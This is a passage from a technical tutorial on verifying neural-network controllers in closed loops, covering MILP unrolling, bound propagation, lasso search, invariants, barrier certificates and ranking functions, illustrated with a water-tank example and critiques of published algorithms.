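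A checker also needs to negate the whole formula at once. Every tank satisfies "x ≤ 5 or x ≥ 5", but neither half is true of every tank, so checking the halves separately would wrongly reject the formula. The time limits of nested operators add up, so checking □≤t ◇≤t φ requires looking up to 2t steps ahead, with 2t copies of the loop.

### The formula as part of the network

STL2NN instead turns the formula itself into a ReLU network. The formula is written in signal temporal logic (STL), which is related to LTL but has time limits on its operators and gives each formula a numerical value, called its robustness, as well as a truth value. For example, the robustness of x ≤ 3 is 3 − x. "And" takes the minimum of two robustness values and "or" takes the maximum, so "always" is a minimum over time and "eventually" is a maximum. A run satisfies the formula if the robustness is positive and violates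 it if the robustness is negative.

ReLUs can compute both the maximum and the minimum exactly. The maximum is computed in the same way as the highest score of a controller with discrete actions, and the minimum of a and b is a − ReLU(a − b). For ◇≤6 (x ≤ 3), six such maxima combine the seven values 3 − xᵢ into one number. If the plant is also a ReLU network, the unrolled loop and the formula form a single feed-forward network whose inputs are the starting level and the inflows. Checking the specification then means determining whether this network's output can be negative. For the tank, the smallest output is 0.0875 with six steps and −0.025 with five. These are the earlier values of s with the opposite sign.

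Any verifier for stand-alone networks can answer this question, including tools that don't handle time, but the formula adds neurons that may switch. STL2NN adds six neurons for the same requirement that the direct encoding handled without any 0/1 variables for the formula. A ReLU network is also continuous, so it can only approximate a controller that jumps between "push left" and "push right", whereas a MILP represents the jump exactly.

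### From a student report to controllers with memory

Most of the work on direct encodings comes from one group at Imperial College London. In a 2017 student report, *Verification of feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Maganti described an LTL check for closed loops. The check enclosed the set of possible states after each step in linear constraints and continued from that enclosure; it did not yet use unrolling. It was sound, but Maganti worked out the enclosures fully only for two dimensions and implemented only parts of the algorithm.

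In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018), Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues replaced the enclosures with copies of the exact constraints. They call the result a linear program, although it contains 0/1 variables, and they prove that deciding whether a loop can reach a target set after a given number of steps is NP-complete. Their tool NSVerify checked a network trained to keep a pendulum upright. In one test, the solver found a state in which the pendulum was falling to the left and the controller pushed it slightly further left. The mirror-image problem for the right side had no solution, so the controller treated the two sides differently.

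The pendulum model needed 246 0/1 variables per step. Checking one step took 0.06 seconds, and checking eight took 77 to 150 seconds. To make the model piecewise linear, Akintunde and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to approximate sine and cosine. Unlike the enclosures of the previous section, these approximations don't necessarily contain the true behaviour, so a proof about the model applies to the pendulum only with a separate bound on the error.

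Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) then studied controllers with memory in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. These controllers are recurrent networks, whose action at step n depends on all n observations so far. The paper's tool, RNSVerify, replaces the recurrent network at each step with a feed-forward network that processes the entire history again. The first step needs one copy of the recurrent layer, the second needs two, and k steps need k(k + 1)/2 in total. For a pendulum controller with 16 recurrent units, the program grew from 273 variables for one step to 4,970 for eight. A second version, which transforms all observations at the start and then passes them along, reached 11,130 variables and was slower.

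RNSVerify checks the bounded "until" formula φ U≤k ψ by extending runs one step at a time, without writing out the whole formula. At each step, it keeps only the runs on which ψ has not yet held. If none remain, the formula is true. If any remaining run violates φ at the current step, the formula is false. Otherwise RNSVerify extends the remaining runs by another step, and if any still remain at step k, the formula is false.

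The specification (x ≤ 7) U≤6 (x ≤ 3) can be checked for a tank that starts at level 7 or lower. The highest possible levels at steps 0 to 5 are 7, 4.9, 3.85, 3.325, 3.0625 and 2.93125. At step 5 every run is at or below 3, so the program returns "true" without computing the sixth step. If the tank may start full, at level 10, the program returns "false" before the first step, because that level violates both inequalities.

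Longer runs do not always take longer to check. In one series of pendulum tests, RNSVerify needed 32 seconds for seven steps and 0.7 seconds for eight, probably because a violation existed by the eighth step. Finding one bad run is often much quicker than proving that none exists.

By 2020, the group had also handled environments that can respond to the same action in several ways. Hosseini and colleagues report that a 2023 encoding removed the repeated copies of the network by treating the controller's memory as part of the state, so the program needs only one copy per step. Their 2025 method extends this encoding to several controllers acting at once and to nested formulas, and is designed to avoid much of the integer search.

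### Cheap bounds before exact search

The method begins with bound propagation through time. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every state variable and memory unit at the start, then propagates these bounds through the whole loop, one step at a time, up to the step named in the requirement. The resulting box contains every state the loop can reach at that step. The procedure returns "true" if the entire box satisfies the requirement and "unknown" otherwise, so it is sound but incomplete.

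How well the method works depends on how it computes the bounds. The tank's level starts between 0 and 10 and the pump removes between 0 and 4, so interval arithmetic puts the next level between −4 and 10.4. The upper bound then rises by 0.4 at every step, because the intervals include the case of a full tank and an idle pump. Linear bound propagation keeps linear inequalities between neurons and inputs, including that the neuron's output is at least x − 2. This inequality gives x' ≤ 0.5x + 1 + w. The upper bounds then match the levels of the run from a full tank, falling to 2.9125, and prove the six-step requirement without any search.

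The last test is whether the box satisfies c·x ≤ d. The published algorithm evaluates c·x only at the corner with all the lower bounds and the corner with all the upper bounds, which is not enough if c has both positive and negative entries. On the unit square, for example, x₁ − x₂ is 0 at both corners but 1 at (1, 0). A correct test evaluates c·x using the upper bound for each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound for each with a negative one. This error does not affect requirements on a single variable, such as an angle.

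Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the loss of precision with a small recurrent network. At each step it receives two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z' = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z),

where z is a memory that starts at 0. The bounds allow y₁ to be 1 while y₂ is 0, so the upper bound on z grows by 1 at each step. After two steps they still prove z ≤ 2, but after three they only show z ≤ 3. In fact z never leaves 0, because y₁ can't exceed y₂.

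When the bounds are inconclusive, the second algorithm, recursive MILP, runs. To build the constraints for step t, it builds those for step t − 1 and then adds one copy of the loop that connects the two states. At step 0 it returns the constraints on the initial states and memory. The solver maximises c·x at the last step and compares the result with d. Apart from rounding, this is exact, so the algorithm is sound and complete for bounded formulas, provided the loop is piecewise linear and the solver finishes in time.

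Adaptive splitting links the two algorithms by using the propagated bounds to find neurons that can't switch and replacing each of them with a linear equation. In the small network, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ = x₁ + x₂ and each step needs two 0/1 variables instead of three. The exact program then proves that z stays at 0 in each step. The replacement is valid for every possible run, so the method remains complete.

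The bounds can even remove all the 0/1 variables. If the tank starts between 5 and 10, its lowest possible levels are 5, 3.5, 2.75, 2.375 and so on, always above 2, so the pump never switches off and no 0/1 variables are needed. A plain LP can then check any single linear inequality at a chosen step, however many steps away. If the tank may start empty, computing bounds in the same way removes none of the 0/1 variables.

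### How far the horizon reaches

Hosseini and colleagues timed their method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad in unpredictable wind. The controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units each. The method checks whether the craft's angle stays within a given limit of upright after exactly t steps. The table shows the range of times in seconds across limits of π/30, π/20 and π/10. Every run had a timeout of 10,000 seconds.

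| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP alone | With bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | timed out | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | timed out | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Encoding the memory directly gives the biggest speedup. At step 5, recursive MILP alone is about 100 times as fast as RNSVerify, which doesn't finish from step 6 on. The newer additions help less. Hosseini and colleagues report a speedup over plain recursive MILP of around an order of magnitude at larger time steps, but in their figures the factor is 3.5 to 4 at step 10 and less than 2 from step 5 to step 8. It exceeds ten only in the first three steps, where bound propagation alone sometimes settles the question.

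The times in all three columns rise steeply with the number of steps. Even with the additions, going from seven steps to ten multiplies the time by four to six. The spacecraft also needs many more than ten steps to land.

Another experiment used Simple Spread, a game in which two or four agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent's controller has two recurrent layers of eight units, and the requirements concern only the first agent. Let p mean that this agent is close to a landmark. Hosseini and colleagues checked ◇≤t □≤t p, which requires the agent to reach a landmark and stay at one, and □≤t ◇≤t p, which requires it to keep coming back. They raised t from 0 to 9, and the running time grew almost exponentially with t with both two and four agents.

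Hosseini and colleagues report that the first formula holds and the second fails, but both verdicts can't be right, because the first formula implies the second. If p holds for t + 1 moments in a row, starting no later than time t, then any other stretch of t + 1 moments that starts by time t overlaps this one, and so contains a moment at which p holds. The two formulas or their verdicts were most likely swapped in print. The inconsistency doesn't affect the growth in running time.

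### Disproving "eventually" with a lasso

Some bounded checks also settle requirements without a time limit. The tank always gets down to 3 within six steps, so it also satisfies ◇(x ≤ 3). A bounded check can also disprove "always" by finding a violation within k steps, but it can't disprove a liveness property such as "eventually", because a finite record can't rule out that the property is met later.

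A lasso, which is a run that returns to an earlier state, can disprove the claim that the system eventually reaches a goal. To find one, the program unrolls the control loop for t steps and requires the goal to be false at every step and the last state to equal an earlier one. Making the two states equal takes one equation per coordinate of the state, including the controller's memory. The steps between them can then repeat forever, with the same inflows or gusts of wind each time. The same lasso disproves φ U ψ if ψ is the goal.

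Suppose wear weakens the tank's pump, so that it removes only 0.3·ReLU(x − 2). With the maximum inflow of 0.4, the next level is 0.7x + 1 whenever the pump is on. The solver searches for a level above 3 that returns to itself after one step and finds x = 10/3, where the pump removes as much as flows in. This one-step lasso disproves ◇(x ≤ 3) and also ◇□(x ≤ 3), which is the second half of the tank's specification. Any constant inflow w above 0.3 produces a similar lasso, because the level can rest at 2 + w/0.3. For the original pump, the resting level is 2 + 2w, which is at most 2.8, so the search finds nothing above 3.

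All the states of a lasso must belong to the same run. The algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues print tests a weaker condition. It computes the set of states that runs can reach at each step without having met the goal, and reports a lasso as soon as two of these sets overlap. For the original tank and the goal x ≤ 3, the set contains the levels above 3 and up to 10 at step 0, and those above 3 and up to 6.4 at step 1. These sets overlap, so the algorithm returns "false", although the tank always reaches its goal. The overlap shows only that one run can be at level 5 at step 0 and another run can be at level 5 at step 1. The test is correct if there is a single initial state and the surroundings are deterministic. In general, the unrolled program must include an equation requiring two states of the same run to be equal.

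Lasso search also needs exact constraints, as Hosseini and colleagues point out, because an enclosure may contain lassos that no real run follows. For example, if the constraints only require the pump to remove between 0 and 4, they allow the level to stay at 5 with 0.4 flowing in and 0.4 pumped out, but the real pump removes 1.5 at that level. Bound propagation therefore cannot replace the MILP here, though its bounds can still fix neurons that never switch.

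Hosseini and colleagues applied bounded checks and lasso search to a pendulum that starts in an uncertain position and has to swing up. The requirement is ◇(y ≥ 1 − ε), where y is the height of the free end and 1 is fully upright. They tested three recurrent controllers, each with four values of ε from 0.15 to 0.01, searching up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone did not settle any of the twelve cases.

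The search took roughly half a minute to three minutes for the controller with a single layer of 10 units, which performed worst. With 20 units, Hosseini and colleagues report 2,156 seconds for the loosest requirement, at depth 19, and between 5,314 and 6,903 seconds for the other three, at depth 20. With two layers of 10 units, the search finished in time only for the loosest requirement, after 8,626 seconds at depth 18, so the arrangement of the units matters as well as their number. Because the pendulum's starting position is uncertain, a "false" verdict is reliable only if the program required a single run to return to its own earlier state.

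Even an exact search may never give an answer. The original tank violates ◇(x ≤ 2.8), but as shown earlier, no violating run repeats a level. Each bounded check finds a run that is still above 2.8 and each lasso search finds nothing, so the answer remains "unknown" however many steps the program adds. Checking any number of steps without finding a violation also doesn't prove an "always" specification. To prove one, Hosseini and colleagues look for an invariant, a set of states that no step leaves.

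## Proving that something bad never happens

A check over k steps cannot prove an "always" requirement, because the first violation may come at step k + 1. Suppose the tank's pump is worn and removes only 0.04·ReLU(x − 2), and the tank starts at level 3 or lower. With maximal inflow, the level rises slowly towards 12. Starting from 3, it reaches 9.93 after 36 steps and 10.01 after 37, so every check of up to 36 steps succeeds although the tank can overflow. No algorithm can compute a sufficient number of steps in advance for every loop, because such an algorithm could decide whether a loop ever reaches a target set, which is an undecidable problem.

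An invariant makes counting steps unnecessary. It is a set I of states that meets three conditions:

1. I contains every initial state.
2. No step leads from a state in I to a state outside I, whatever the surroundings do.
3. I contains no bad state.

Every run starts in I by the first condition and stays there by the second, so by the third it never reaches a bad state. If the controller has memory, each element of I must pair a physical state with a memory state.

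### Checking a candidate

Suppose the candidate I is a polyhedron, a set with flat faces described by the inequalities g₁·x ≤ h₁ to gₘ·x ≤ hₘ. Checking the second condition means solving the one-step LP from earlier once for each activation region and each face j. Each LP maximizes gⱼ·x' over the states in both I and the region and over all permitted disturbances, and the maximum must be at most hⱼ. With R regions and m faces, there are R·m LPs to solve.

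The other two conditions don't involve the network. If the initial states also form a polyhedron, checking the first condition takes one LP per face of I, which maximises gⱼ·x over the initial states. For a requirement c·x ≤ d, checking the third condition takes a single LP, which maximises c·x over I.

The tank has two regions, and an interval of levels has two faces, its lower and upper ends. The LPs give these results:

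| Candidate | Pump | Lowest next level | Highest next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | idle | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0 to 10 | running | 2 | 6.4 |
| 0 to 3 | idle | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0 to 3 | running | 2 | 2.9 |

Both intervals are invariants. The first proves □(x ≤ 10), so the tank never overflows. The second shows that once the level is 3 or lower, it stays there. Since every run gets down to 3 within six steps, this proves ◇□(x ≤ 3), the other half of the specification.

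For a large network, the number of regions makes this approach slow. The big-M encoding combines all regions into one MILP per face, and the triangle relaxation reduces this to one LP per face. The relaxed check is sound but may reject a valid invariant.

A requirement can hold without being an invariant. For example, suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at distance d with speed v. In each step, it covers the distance v and then halves its speed, so d' = d − v and v' = v/2. From distance 10 and speed 4, it covers 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which stays below 8, so it never hits the wall. Yet the set d ≥ 0 is not an invariant, because it includes a cart at distance 1 with speed 4, which hits the wall in the next step. The smaller set given by v ≥ 0 and d ≥ 2v is an invariant, because d' − 2v' = d − 2v. The safety proof therefore needs a relation between distance and speed that isn't part of the requirement.

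### Finding a candidate

If an "always" requirement holds, the set of all reachable states is an invariant that proves it, but this set may have no finite description. Hosseini and colleagues search for an invariant in two ways at once. The first search starts with the initial states and adds the states that runs can reach after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The second starts with the whole state space and repeatedly applies the step to the entire set, which gives smaller and smaller sets. It succeeds once the set contains only states that meet the requirement. The algorithm returns "false" if the first search finds a violation and "unknown" if both reach a depth limit.

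Suppose the tank starts between 0 and 2.5 and the requirement is □(x ≤ 3). In the first search, the upper end of the set rises from 2.5 to 2.65, 2.725 and 2.7625, approaching 2.8 but never reaching it, so the search never ends. In the second search, the upper end follows the run from a full tank with maximal inflow and falls to 2.9125, which proves the requirement after six steps. This works because the pump brings the level down from anywhere in the tank. The second search fails if the loop can't recover from some states, such as a cart about to hit the wall, even if no run visits them.

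The printed algorithm checks the requirement from step 1 onwards but not in the initial states. For a tank that may start full and the requirement □(x ≤ 7), it would wrongly return "true", because after one step the level is at most 6.4, which lies within the starting range from 0 to 10. Checking the initial states as well fixes the error.

Checking the requirement at each depth means solving a MILP over the unrolled loop. Deciding whether a step has added any new states is harder, because ruling this out requires showing that some earlier run reaches each state reached in that step. If explicit inequalities describe the earlier sets, a MILP can search for a state that violates at least one inequality of each set. But the unrolled constraints also contain the variables of all intermediate steps, and eliminating these can produce exponentially many inequalities. Boxes from bound propagation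 are easier to compare, but with them an apparent violation only justifies the verdict "unknown".

Another approach fixes the directions of the polyhedron's faces in advance and searches only for their positions. The result is called a template polyhedron, and the simplest template is a box. No box that contains a state with the cart moving is an invariant, because from the box's smallest distance and highest speed, the next step reduces the distance further and leaves the box. Adding the direction d − 2v to the template solves the problem, but a person has to come up with that direction.

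With the directions fixed, LPs can compute how far each face has to move outwards to include all next states. Repeating this may never end, as with the tank, whose upper limit keeps approaching 2.8. The alternative is to treat the position of the face as an unknown. For the interval from 0 to h, with h at least 2, the highest next level while the pump runs is 0.5h + 1.4. The condition 0.5h + 1.4 ≤ h gives h ≥ 2.8. The factor 0.5 is the multiplier that proves the bound in the LP. With several faces, the multipliers are usually unknown too, and the conditions contain products of multipliers and face positions, so the search is no longer an LP. Fixing either the multipliers or the positions makes it an LP again, so a program can alternate between fixing one and solving for the other.

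### Balancing a pole forever

Hosseini and colleagues tested their two searches on Cart Pole, a simulation in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The pole starts upright with the cart at the centre of the track. The pole's angle must never exceed a limit ε, and the cart must never move more than 1 unit from the centre. The requirement as printed limits the angle on one side only. Hosseini and colleagues trained three recurrent controllers and checked each with ε set to 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees, up to a depth of 9, with a timeout of 10,000 seconds.

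The controller with 16 units violated all four requirements, and the algorithm found each violation in two to three seconds. The controller with two layers of 16 units met all four, and the algorithm proved each in 5 to 12 seconds. For the controller with a single layer of 32 units, the first search found an invariant for the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds, at depth 3. The algorithm timed out at depth 9 for the 6- and 18-degree limits, and stopped at depth 8 after 7,571 seconds for the 9-degree limit.

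The results for the 32-unit controller are inconsistent. An invariant that keeps the angle below 4.5 degrees also keeps it below 6, 9 and 18, so the three looser requirements should also have been proved by depth 3. Either the table contains a misprint or the implementation differs from the printed algorithm. The proofs also concern a piecewise linear approximation of the cart's equations and, as with the pendulum, apply to the simulation only with a separate bound on the approximation error.

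### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant using a function instead of a list of faces. The function h must be at least 0 on all initial states and negative on all bad ones, and no run may leave the set where h ≥ 0. For the tank and the limit of 3, h(x) = 3 − x works. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to represent h, since a small network can describe a set with many faces.

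Training alone doesn't guarantee a valid certificate, so a verifier looks for states that violate the conditions, and training continues with these counterexamples. *Learning Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (2024) points out that a new round may not bring the function closer to a valid one, so the loop may never end. It proposes training the network first and then using counterexamples to adjust only the last layer, a procedure that is guaranteed to terminate. With the earlier layers fixed, h is linear in the remaining weights. If the condition has the form h(x') ≥ γ·h(x), with a fixed γ between 0 and 1, each counterexample adds a linear inequality on these weights.

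Many barrier certificates are for continuous time, where a differential equation ẋ = f(x) gives the speed and direction of change in each state. A run can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, where h = 0, so it is enough to check the direction of movement there. For example, the tank's level might change at the rate w − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2). The boundary of the set x ≤ 3 is the level 3, where this rate is at most 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the level cannot rise above 3.

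If h is a ReLU network, its boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where h has no gradient. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for this case. If wᵢ is the gradient of h in region i, the set is an invariant exactly when wᵢ·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point of every region that contains a full piece of the boundary. Regions that the boundary only touches at an edge or corner don't matter. An earlier exact method (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also has to examine every combination of regions that meet. If ten regions share a point, there are 1,023 combinations, whereas the new condition requires at most ten checks.

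The algorithm picks two random points at which h has opposite signs and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a first region on the boundary. It then follows the boundary into the neighbouring regions. An LP determines whether the boundary passes through each face of a region, and further LPs test whether a neighbour contains a full piece of the boundary. The last step minimises wᵢ·f(x) over the boundary piece in each region, which is an LP only if f is linear. Otherwise, a local optimiser first looks for a violation. If it finds none, the SMT solver dReal tries to prove that none exists, but dReal tolerates small numerical errors, so a violation it reports may be false.

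Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates for four systems. They proved 17 valid and refuted the other 7. For each system, the table shows the time for the largest single-layer certificate that they proved valid.

| System | State variables | Equations | Neurons in h | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | nonlinear | 96 | 95 |
| Complex | 3 | nonlinear | 96 | 470 |
| Linear4d | 4 | linear | 48 | 9,993 |
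| Decay | 6 | nonlinear | 20 | 19,842 |

Linear4d needs only LPs to check the direction of movement, but with 48 neurons it still took almost three hours. Although each LP is easy to solve, the number of regions grows so quickly with the number of state variables that the whole problem is still hard. The method of Zhang and colleagues verified only 5 of the 24 certificates and was slower in all but one case. In these tests, f is a fixed equation and h is the only network. A ReLU controller would add more regions, and each piece of the boundary would have to be divided further along them.

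### Bounds instead of exact regions

Other methods bound the barrier condition over small parts of the state space instead of enumerating regions. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) covers the state space with simplices. On each simplex, it computes linear upper and lower bounds for the network, its gradient and the plant's equations.

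The gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer, and the barrier condition multiplies it by the equations of the plant. McCormick envelopes, the four inequalities that enclose a product, keep the bounds linear at each multiplication. This gives a linear condition that implies the barrier condition and holds on a whole simplex if it holds at the corners. If it fails, the method splits the simplex and tries again. The method needs no MILP or SMT solver, and the network may use smooth activation functions as well as ReLUs. Vertovec and colleagues report that the method handles larger networks than SMT-based verification.

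Verifying a control barrier function shows that at least one permitted action keeps the system in the safe set, but not that a given neural controller chooses such an action. An engineer can use the function in a safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions while the system is running. Verifying a fixed controller instead requires a condition that contains the action this controller takes.

The verifier α,β-CROWN can handle that condition too. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier combines the controller, the plant and the certificate into a single function and computes linear bounds on that function. It accepts only boxes as input domains, so a condition on the set h ≥ 0 must first be rewritten to require that, for every state in a surrounding box, either the state lies outside the set or the next state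 lies inside it. If the bounds on a box are inconclusive, the verifier splits the box in two. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, which Li and colleagues see as the main advantage over SMT and MILP solvers, since those make little use of graphics processors.

In the tank example with the set x ≤ 3, the condition "x > 3 or x' ≤ 3" must hold for every level x from 0 to 10. The next level x' is at most 0.5x + 1 + w. The method halves each interval on which neither part of the condition is certain to hold throughout, which takes four cuts, at 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 3.125. The three upper pieces lie above 3, and the next level from the two lower pieces is at most 2.65 and 2.9625 respectively, which completes the proof.

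The set x ≤ 2.8 is also an invariant, but this method can't prove it, because proofs by splitting need an invariant with some slack. The piece that contains 2.8 always extends slightly above it, so the bound on the next level is always slightly above 2.8 too. The verifier keeps splitting until its time runs out and then returns "unknown", whereas an LP gives a maximum of exactly 2.8, apart from rounding.

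### Proving the plant safe before looking at the network

The invariant may already exist. For systems such as cruise control and collision avoidance, engineers have proved which actions are safe in each state, independently of any particular controller. This set of permitted actions is called a control envelope. For the tank, since x' = x − a + w, removing at least x − 9.6 and at most x always keeps the level between 0 and 10. The only remaining step is to prove that the network stays within these limits. Solving LPs shows that the pump always removes at least 3.6 more than the lower limit and never more than x.

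*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) develops this idea into a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a proof that the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof is in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations, and a theorem prover checks it. VerSAILLE then derives a formula that specifies the permitted actions in each state, and a network verifier checks that the controller obeys the formula everywhere in the invariant. This check covers a single decision and doesn't involve the plant's motion. If it succeeds, the guarantee for unlimited time applies to the network.

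The formula is rarely linear. For example, in cruise control the stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore add an algorithm called Mosaic, which bounds the nonlinear constraints above and below with piecewise linear ones and splits the problem into linear queries for an existing verifier. When the verifier reports a violation, Mosaic examines the whole activation region around it. The network is linear in that region, so an SMT solver can check the original nonlinear formula with only the network's inputs as unknowns. This check removes false alarms and makes the method sound and complete for polynomial formulas and piecewise linear networks.

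Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advice determines which one is used. They considered all situations within the permitted ranges in which the other aircraft flies level, and left out the advice "clear of conflict". Two of the networks, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend", were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. For "do not climb", the linear approximation alone produced false alarms, so the proof depended on the exact check.

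The other six networks were unsafe. Listing all the regions with violations took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network, and each list contained 5,259 to 49,428 regions. In one case, the aircraft has already been instructed to climb when the network outputs an instruction to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft was allowed to climb or descend, a partial search found violations even for the two networks that were safe in level flight.

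VerSAILLE requires a proven envelope, and it covers only networks without memory. An action outside the envelope may still be safe, because the envelope may forbid more than necessary. For example, a pump that removed nothing at level 9.8 would violate the tank's envelope, but the tank would not overflow if little water flowed in and the pump resumed at the next step.

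## Proving that something good happens eventually, or again and again

An invariant can't prove that a run reaches a goal, because a run that stands still also stays inside the invariant. The earlier bounded check used six copies of the loop to prove that the tank always gets down to level 3, but a slower system needs more copies. If the pump removed a constant 0.41 at every level above 3, the level could take 700 steps to fall from 10 to 3, and the program would need 700 copies. A ranking function needs only one copy in both cases.

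### A quantity that runs out

A ranking function V assigns a number to every state. As long as the run is outside the goal, V must meet two conditions:

1. V never falls below some fixed number B.
2. Every step lowers V by at least ε, where ε is a fixed positive number.

From a starting state x₀, V can fall by ε at most (V(x₀) − B)/ε times, so the run can't stay outside the goal forever.

For the tank and the goal x ≤ 3, we can use the level itself as V, so V(x) = x. Above 3 the pump is running and the next level is 0.5x + 1 + w, so V falls by 0.5x − 1 − w. An LP finds the smallest decrease by minimising this expression subject to 3 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ w ≤ 0.4. The minimum is 0.1, at x = 3 and w = 0.4. The level starts at 10 or below and falls by at least 0.1 per step while it is above 3, so every run reaches 3 or below within 70 steps. Since no run leaves the interval from 0 to 3 once it has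 entered, this proves ◇□(x ≤ 3).

The true worst case is 6 steps. The bound of 70 is loose because a single ε has to cover all levels, although a full tank loses at least 3.6 in its first step. The function V(x) = log₂(x − 2.8) gives the exact answer. The distance to 2.8 at least halves at each step, so V falls by at least 1 per step, and the difference in V between level 10 and level 3 is only 5.17. But a logarithm isn't linear, so an LP can't check it directly. The loose bound is enough to prove "eventually" without a time limit.

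The decrease must have a fixed positive minimum. For the goal x ≤ 2.8, the LP gives a minimum decrease of 0, and the proof correctly fails because the level can approach 2.8 forever without reaching it.

The proof also fails for the worn pump, which removes only 0.3·ReLU(x − 2). The decrease is then 0.3x − 0.6 − w, and its minimum above level 3 is −0.1. No other choice of V would work, because the one-step lasso at level 10/3 returns to the same level, so V cannot decrease along it. In general, however, a failed attempt rules out only the function tested.

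With a larger network, checking a given V takes one LP per activation region, or a single MILP that minimises V(x) − V(x') over the big-M encoding of the loop.

### Farkas' lemma

These programs check a function V that a person has supplied. A program can also search for V by treating the function's coefficients as unknowns, but then the coefficients have to satisfy the decrease condition for infinitely many levels and inflows at once. Farkas' lemma reduces this requirement to finitely many conditions.

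Let P be the polyhedron of all points z with Az ≤ b, and suppose P contains at least one point. Then

c·z ≤ d for every z in P

exactly when there is a list of multipliers λ ≥ 0 with

λᵀA = cᵀ and λᵀb ≤ d.

Multiplying linear inequalities by nonnegative numbers, adding the results, and possibly loosening the constant clearly gives a valid consequence. The lemma adds the converse, that every linear consequence can be obtained this way. In the companion version for empty polyhedra, Az ≤ b has no solution exactly when some λ ≥ 0 gives λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0, which makes the weighted sum the false inequality 0 ≤ λᵀb. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that verifiers output multipliers of both kinds as evidence that others can check.

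For the tank, the proof of the minimum decrease is the identity

0.5x − 1 − w − 0.1 = 0.5·(x − 3) + 1·(0.4 − w).

The multipliers are 0.5 and 1. Neither bracket is negative for the permitted values, so the left side isn't negative either, and V falls by at least 0.1.

Now let V(x) = m·x + k with unknown m and k. The condition is that m·(0.5x − 1 − w) ≥ ε for all x from 3 to 10 and all w from 0 to 0.4. These two ranges consist of four inequalities, so the proof needs four multipliers p, q, r and s, none of them negative. Apart from a constant, m·(0.5x − 1 − w) − ε must equal

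p·(x − 3) + q·(10 − x) + r·w + s·(0.4 − w).

Comparing the terms one by one gives three conditions:

- for x: 0.5m = p − q;
- for w: −m = r − s;
- for the constants: −m − ε ≥ −3p + 10q + 0.4s.

The conditions no longer contain x or w, and they are linear in m, ε and the multipliers. The constant k cancels because the decrease depends only on differences in V. Doubling V also doubles the decrease, so the LP limits m to at most 1 and maximises ε. It returns m = 1, ε = 0.1, p = 0.5, s = 1 and q = r = 0, which gives the proof above.

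A controller with many activation regions needs a separate set of multipliers for each region. The sets share the coefficients of V, so the search is still one LP, though possibly a huge one. The lemma doesn't extend to MILPs, since a fact about whole numbers may have no short proof by multipliers. Programs that use the big-M encoding therefore usually refine V with counterexamples, as in the search for barrier certificates. They solve an LP to get candidate coefficients and a MILP to search for a state where those coefficients fail.

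### When the distance first grows

It can be hard to find a quantity that falls at every step. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues verified a network that steers one spacecraft to dock with another. They measured the distance as |x| + |y|, which is piecewise linear. But this distance may grow at first if the spacecraft is drifting away, because it has to brake before it can return.

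They therefore used k-induction, which resembles a bounded check but starts from an arbitrary state instead of an initial one. It compares each state with the state k steps later and requires that either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least ε. The program starts with k = 1 and raises it until Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, finds no exception or k reaches 20. In these tests Marabou solved its MILPs with Gurobi.

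Mandal and colleagues considered positions within 25 metres of the target, and speeds of up to 0.2 metres per second, in each direction. They split this box into 71 parts and proved the property for every part. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half of the parts took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The parts near the target were the hardest.

The original controller, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, failed this test. In many parts of the box, Marabou found counterexamples for every k, including a run that moves steadily away from the target for many steps before turning. Mandal and colleagues then trained a new network with two layers of 20 ReLUs and rewarded it for reducing |x| + |y|, so the proof applies to a controller they designed for it.

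The proof doesn't show that the spacecraft arrives. The distance and speed could go from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1 and back again forever, with one of the two numbers falling at every step. Mandal and colleagues conclude only that the spacecraft eventually moves towards the target, and they leave to future work the proof that it then keeps getting closer. Even the weaker conclusion needs an invariant, because it assumes that the property holds at every state of the run, and a run might leave the box.

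They also tried dividing the state space into cells, as in the explicit check of the tank. The graph of cells contained cycles however finely they divided the space, so they could not use it to prove arrival.

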